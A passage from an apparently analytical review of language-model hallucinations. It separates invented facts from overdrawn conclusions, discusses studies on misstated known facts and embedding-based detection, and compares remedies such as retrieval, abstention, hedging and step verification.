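For type III, Marín used 817 pairs of true answers and common misconceptions. The main measure did no better than chance. Marín's conclusion that this kind of geometry can't separate such errors from correct answers is a little too strong, because by simple similarity the false answer was closer to the question than the true answer was about 64% of the time. That signal may come from differences in writing style, though.

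The taxonomy is useful for choosing a detector but is weak evidence that errors fall into naturally distinct kinds. Marín defines the types by where the answers lie, so it is unsurprising that a method based on location finds some types more easily than others. The evidence is also limited because the false answers for type II came from one English speaker.

None of the types is for overdrawn conclusions, and none of the experiments tests them. E repeats the study's vocabulary, so its embedding would probably be close to the study's and it would pass as grounded. If it were false, it would count as type III. A wrong licensing date would probably also be type III, because it looks so much like the right one, while an invented licensing agency might be type II. The types therefore don't match the distinction between invented answers and unsupported conclusions. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations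 via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026), by Matic Korun, also has three types, based on clusters of individual tokens: vague output, output from the wrong area of meaning, and output on subjects the model has no structure for. An overdrawn conclusion doesn't clearly fit any of these either.

### Errors about known facts

Missing knowledge can explain many invented answers, but not E. This doesn't show that the two errors have different causes, because models also misstate facts that they can supply when asked directly.

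Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, looked for this in the written reasoning of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 2,500 mathematical problems:

1. A larger model judged whether the final answer was right.
2. If it was wrong, the larger model found the faulty step and labelled it as either a conflict with the context or a factual error.
3. For a factual error, it turned the fact into a separate question and put that to the small model.
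4. A wrong reply counted as a gap in knowledge. A right reply meant that the model had the fact and had misstated it while reasoning.

| Outcome | Before training | After training for consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 66.3% | 72.2% |
| Misstated a known fact | 22.8% | 16.9% |
| Conflict with the context | 7.1% | 7.7% |
| Gap in knowledge | 3.8% | 3.2% |

About two thirds of the wrong answers therefore involved a fact that the model could state correctly elsewhere. A second judging model gave similar proportions.

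Hu and colleagues blame interference from the surrounding reasoning, but step 4 doesn't prove it. Suppose a model gets a certain fact right nine times in ten, whatever the context. When it gets the fact wrong, a second attempt will succeed nine times in ten, and the procedure will count a random error as caused by the context. Better evidence comes from another of their experiments, in which adding irrelevant conditions to school mathematics problems lowered the same model's accuracy from 90% to 75%.

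The procedure also has no category for invalid inferences. If a model wrote that 1,024 divided by 33 leaves a remainder of 29 but answered correctly when asked separately, the procedure would probably count the error as a misstated fact, so some of the 22.8% are likely to be ordinary reasoning mistakes.

Larger models make related errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* tested eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models on 2,925 questions. In one setting, the hallucination rate ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. The models made many errors even when they correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* likewise attributes such errors to unstable retrieval.

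These cases are mixed because the output looks like an invented answer, but the model had the information and failed to apply it, as it does when it draws E from a study whose limits are clear. A strong association may explain both failures. It can't explain every invented answer, because if a birthday never appeared in the training text, the model has no correct date for an association to override.

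Pressure to answer is a second possible cause of both invented answers and unsupported conclusions. If training rewards a definite reply, a model may invent a date, and it may also extend a finding about 20 patients to most adults with migraine. Yu and colleagues think there is fairly good evidence that rewards favour answering, but they note that nobody has trained copies of one model changing only the rewards.

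An invented fact can also lead to an unsupported conclusion. Yu and colleagues cite research on graph colouring, a puzzle in which linked points must have different colours. Some models invented links and then reasoned correctly from them. Gekhman and colleagues found that, for the same question, reasoning that contained a false fact ended in a wrong answer more often than reasoning that didn't. They did not insert the false facts themselves, so this association doesn't prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers.

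### Which remedies work for which error

The practical case for a distinction is strongest here. The table compares the likely effect of several measures on two statements about drug D.

| Measure | C, the Canadian licence | E, most adults with migraine improve |
|---|---|---|
| Supply Canada's list of licensed drugs | Settles it | No effect |
| Supply the full text of the study | Little effect | Helps if the model heeds the study's limits |
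| Supply a large, representative trial | Little effect | Could settle it |
| Decline to answer | Usually right | Withholds a real finding |
| Add "may" | Still has no basis | Can match the evidence |
| Narrow the claim | Nothing to narrow it to | Usually the best correction |

Cossio recommends retrieving documents to reduce factual errors, and using consistency checks or better reasoning to reduce output that departs from its source. Singha Roy and colleagues' results support part of this advice, since Claude Sonnet 5 overstated many of its conclusions even when it had every cited document.

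Consistency checks compare a model's answers only with one another, so they can miss errors that the model makes consistently. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, training for consistency cut misstatements of known facts by about a quarter. Gaps in knowledge fell by only about 15 cases in 2,500, which could be chance. A consistency check would also miss a model that drew a general rule from every small study, because its answers would be consistent.

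Abstention works best against invented answers. Someone who asks when Canada licensed drug D is better off with "I don't know" than with a made-up year, and Kim and colleagues found that inviting such replies removed most of the confident errors that persisted under rewording. Abstention also suits a mathematics problem with a missing number. But someone who asks for a summary of the migraine study wants to know what happened to the 20 patients, and declining to answer would withhold that. If the user asks directly whether the drug helps most people, "the study doesn't show that" is a good reply because it abstains only from the broad claim, not from the narrow one.

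Hedging can turn an unsupported conclusion into a fair one, but it doesn't give an invented answer any basis. "The drug may help many other adults with migraine" is a fair conclusion from a small, promising study, because the weaker wording matches the weaker evidence. "The drug may have been licensed in Canada in 2024" implies that there is some evidence for Canada and for that year. If there is none, the hedge only makes an invention sound careful. A hedge is informative when the model has partial knowledge, for example if it is right 60% of the time when it says "probably 2024".

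Checking the reasoning and checking the facts also catch different errors. Yu and colleagues point out that a program that verifies each step can miss a false premise, while one that verifies facts can miss an invalid step. Checking only the final answer can catch both. In the calculation with the wrong remainder, anyone can establish that the answer is 3, not 27, without reading the model's reasoning. E's conclusion can't be checked this way because nobody has run the trial that would settle it. The only way to show that it goes too far is to examine the step from 20 patients to most adults.
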